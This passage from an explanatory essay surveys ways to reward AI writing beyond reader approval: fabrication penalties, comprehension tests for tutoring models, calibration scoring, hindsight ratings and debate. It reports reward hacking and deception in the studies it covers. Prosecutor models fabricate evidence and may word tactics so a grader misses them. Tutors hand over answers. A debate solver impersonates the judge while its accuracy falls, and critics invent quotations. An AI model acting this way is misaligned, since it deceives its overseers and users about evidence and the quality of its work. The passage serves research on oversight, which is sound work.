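As a further remedy, Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors to tell real evidence from false, using true items, paraphrased true items, the models' own fabrications, and true items with one detail changed. This variety kept the models from relying on length or style. They became nearly perfect at the task, but as long as inventing evidence earned reward, they used misaligned strategies about as often as without this training. Models trained with the penalty, by contrast, fabricated less without getting much better at recognizing fabrications.

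Like any content criterion, the penalty depends on a grader. A prosecutor gets the same reward whether it gives up a tactic or words it so that the grader misses it. In this experiment, one model played the juror, set the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards, so a prosecutor that had learned to fool that model would also have appeared to use fewer of them. The doctoral students' small check is somewhat reassuring because it included games from penalized models.

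The judge could also compare each claim with a list of evidence. A health service could supply a similar list for its appeal. The condolence letter may have no such list, since only the widow knows whether her husband said what the letter claims. The penalty also covers only what its author counts as misaligned. A public-health appeal could frighten people without penalty under Wei and colleagues' lenient catalogue.

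### Testing what the reader understood

A penalty leaves the original reaction in the reward. A developer can instead ask whether that reaction was the right one to score. For example, a developer who wants students to learn could reward lessons that students feel were clear, but testing what the students can do afterward measures learning more directly. The test still measures an effect on the reader, since two students can learn different amounts from the same lesson.

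The design of the test matters a lot. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewarded a tutoring model when a simulated student could solve the problem after the lesson. The student could still see the conversation, so the tutor could get the reward by giving away the answer, and a second model had to check for leaked answers. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) instead gave the student a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It also replaced everything the tutor had said with a placeholder, so the student could use only what it had written itself during the lesson.

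The student is a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Macina and colleagues didn't ask it to act confused, so its mistakes are its own. It attempts the new problem 16 times without a lesson and 16 times after one. If $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the shares it gets right, the tutor's reward for an improvement is

$$\Delta=\frac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}}$$

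before a discount for very long answers. A student who goes from 4 correct attempts to 10 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score, so $\Delta$ is 0.5.

This test removed the benefit of giving away the answer, but the tutor kept doing it. A 4B tutor trained on the test alone handed over the solution in 61% of lessons, and its students gained about as much as those taught with the full method (0.23 compared with 0.25). Handing over the solution didn't lower the tutor's reward, so training didn't remove the habit. Macina and colleagues therefore added two conditions, that everything the tutor says is correct and that it never hands over the solution. Breaking either one replaces the reward with a penalty. With both conditions, the share of lessons in which the tutor handed over the solution fell to 31%. They ran each version only once, so the exact figures could change with another run.

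So even a good comprehension test needed content criteria beside it. Training on the test also removed teaching methods that help only later. After training, the 27B tutor never set the student independent work, which helps over several problems rather than within one lesson. Encouragement stayed at about 2% of its moves because nothing in the reward favoured it. *PEARL* (2026) instead has a model grade the lesson on a list of teaching criteria that includes emotional support. This can reward encouragement, but it replaces the test with the model's judgement of the teaching.

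Training a model to be understood doesn't improve everything else about its writing either. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model when a listener could answer questions from what it had said. The reward was indirectly related to grammaticality, but training on it didn't improve the model's results on linguistic tests.

The heater company could take the letter away after an owner has read it and ask her whether she can use the heater tonight. The letter that buries this information would fail with owners who stop reading early. It would probably pass if a language model took the test instead, because the model reads all six paragraphs. The test therefore needs real people, or at least a simulated reader that stops where many people stop.

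### Scoring accurate beliefs

For an appeal or a recall letter, the developer may care less about whether readers believe a claim than about whether they believe it to the right degree. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) proposes judging a text by whether it lets readers make calibrated forecasts, meaning that things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Its training objective relies on *proper scoring rules*, which give readers the best expected score when they report the true probability. A simple one is the squared error

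$$E=(q-y)^2$$

where $q$ is the reader's belief, and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better.

The earlier courtroom examples show how this differs from rewarding belief shift. In those examples, 30 of 100 defendants were guilty and the judge started with a belief of 0.3. In the benign example, readers started with a belief of 0.5, and 80% of the claims were true.

| Case | Average belief shift | Average error before | Average error after |
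|---|---|---|---|
| Readers see conclusive evidence and correct their miscalibration | +30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The judge wrongly takes "guilty" as proof | +30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| The judge allows for how the prosecutor chose the evidence | 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| The judge sees a fully informative investigation | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

Belief shift is the same whether readers correct a mistake or fall for one, but squared error falls in the first case and rises in the second. Scoring by squared error also ranks the full investigation above the one the prosecutor selected. The prosecutor's investigation still gets some credit, although it didn't improve the judge's decisions. A developer who cares about decisions could score those instead, and the prosecutor's investigation would then get no credit.

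Scoring readers' accuracy requires a known right answer, which a joke or a condolence letter usually doesn't have. The score also covers only the questions asked, so a letter could leave owners accurate about the fault rate but badly wrong about how long a replacement takes. And a letter that pressures readers into stating the right number would score well, even though they'd have no good reason to believe it.

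### Asking for approval after the facts are known

Approval can become a better target if readers give it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on simulated users' satisfaction, as in the marketplace experiment described earlier. Some of the simulated users rated the conversation as soon as it ended. Others first found out how their purchase had turned out. The researchers then ran a study in which 200 people used one of the two resulting assistants to choose a product whose features they couldn't see:

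| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that lacks the feature the person needs and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest available price for one divided by the price paid. People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought, so a company that ran the most natural test, asking customers as they leave the chat, would have found almost no difference.

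Later ratings are harder to game because the assistant can't change the outcome by talking about it. Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the simulation for the same reason when they simulate the outcome. But the ratings can reflect only what people find out. Buyers in the study learned whether the product met their requirement, and people who bought nothing learned nothing further. Someone who paid £500 when a suitable product cost £400 would have a utility of 0.8 and wouldn't know they could have paid less. An assistant could also talk people out of good purchases without their ever regretting it.

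The heater company could show owners the fault rate and the relevant files, then ask what they now think of the soothing letter. Individual outcomes are a poor guide to rare dangers. If the company waited to see how things turned out, 399 of every 400 owners would have a plug that never overheated, and most of them might look back on the letter as sensible.

The same question is the best measure here for the condolence letter. The widow could be glad of a letter and still object once she learned that the memory in it was invented. Asking grieving people to rate letters this way would be unkind, so a developer would have to ask others to imagine being in their place. None of these experiments tested how well that works.

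### Adding an opponent

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The judge still rewards persuasion, as a judge who hears only one side would. But because one agent's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's tricks.

The hope is that this makes honesty the best strategy. Both sides can use confident language and flattery, so those should roughly cancel out, but usually only one side can point to a real flaw in the other's case. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the hypothesis as the claim that lies are easier to refute than the truth when both sides debate optimally. If one debater told owners they could keep using the heater, the other could quote the sixth paragraph of the company's letter.

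Irving and colleagues also argue by analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited time who works alone can settle questions in the class NP, roughly those whose answers come with a proof short enough to check. With two optimal debaters, the same judge could settle questions in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger, because the judge doesn't need to check a whole argument if the debaters narrow their dispute to a single point. In a first experiment, agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only the six pixels they revealed of a handwritten digit. This competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

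Experiments with language models gave the idea more support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue over questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% when a single consultant argued for one answer and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

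Khan and colleagues made arguments more persuasive by generating several and picking the one a model rated most likely to sway the judge. This made judges more accurate when two debaters answered each other, but less accurate when a lone consultant argued unopposed. The set-up also checked content, because a program verified quotations from the story and the judges were told to trust only those that passed. Selecting among arguments puts weaker pressure on the writing than training a model to persuade.

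### Newer results on debate

Later studies with people mostly support Khan and colleagues' findings. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9% on disputed claims such as those about COVID-19, while a one-sided consultant lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after one-sided advice.

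That is a smaller success than it looks, since guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time. The people who saw debates also started below 50%, so some of the rise could come from becoming less attached to a wrong first answer.

The same arguments did less for model judges, which matters more here because models do most of the grading in training. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports gains in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, on programming and logic puzzles. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better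 than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken. Five pairings can't establish a rule, but a critic that knows no more than the judge probably helps little.

The evidence on whether truth has an advantage is also mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, which supports the hypothesis. But they sometimes wrote more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when defending the opposite side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) discusses an older problem called *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater defends a wrong answer with an argument so long and complicated that the honest opponent can't find a short reply.

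Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate during reinforcement learning in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model solved mathematics problems, a second copy criticized the solution, and a weaker judge model voted on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic got the rest. In a comparison run without a critic, the solver soon learned to sway the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

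With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver stayed accurate. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Staying accurate as training continues matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic was rewarded for persuasion too. In early runs, it won almost every time by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will manipulate the judge by default unless the developer restricts it. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned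 to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

All of this concerns questions with correct answers. An opponent could be useful for the public-health appeal because it would have a reason to point out exaggerated risks, although Kenton and colleagues caution that judges have more trouble recognizing weak arguments outside subjects like mathematics. A critic could also explain why a joke isn't funny, but a judge who has just read the explanation is no longer in the position of someone hearing the joke.

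### Measuring reactions without training on them

The most cautious option is to train only on content and measure readers' reactions separately, so that the policy earns no reward for influencing those readers. For example, the heater company could survey 400 owners after training and estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, the share who felt reassured.

Macina and colleagues come closest to testing this arrangement. They kept several measures of teaching quality out of the reward and used different models to judge the results. Their four main versions of the 4B tutor were almost tied on the learning gain used in training. Yet a scoring model kept out of the reward rated the tutor's reply above a human teacher's in 78% of cases for the full method and only 56% for the version that tested the student on the original problem. These ratings came from a model, though, and don't measure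 how real students reacted.

Keeping reactions out of training is harder than it sounds, because choosing among finished models is also a form of optimization. One method tested by Hackenburg and colleagues made a model's political messages more persuasive without changing the model, just by selecting the replies with the highest predicted effect. If the heater company trained 16 models and released the one whose letters owners found most reassuring, it would be selecting for reassurance. The pressure would be much weaker than in training, because one choice among 16 conveys at most 4 bits of information, but it would add up if the company did this every week.

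Reactions can also be a misleading measure. Users liked OpenAI's sycophantic update in testing. The heater company would do better to ask owners both how they feel and whether they can safely use the heater before replacing the plug. An owner who feels reassured and answers "yes" has misunderstood the letter, and the company can look for the passage that misled her.

The developer loses any direct way to teach the model what works on readers. The loss is small for the recall letter, because a person can turn the survey's findings into content criteria, such as putting the warning first. This is slower than reinforcement learning and depends on someone working out why readers reacted as they did. For the joke, the loss is nearly total, because a survey can show that nobody laughed but doesn't supply a criterion that would make the next joke funnier.

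If a developer keeps the comprehension test out of training, the model also loses the chance to find good methods that nobody listed. During training on the test, the share of the 27B tutor's moves that asked students to justify their reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. The reward had no criterion for this move, although teachers have long known that it helps. Without the test in training, a developer would have had to write one by hand.
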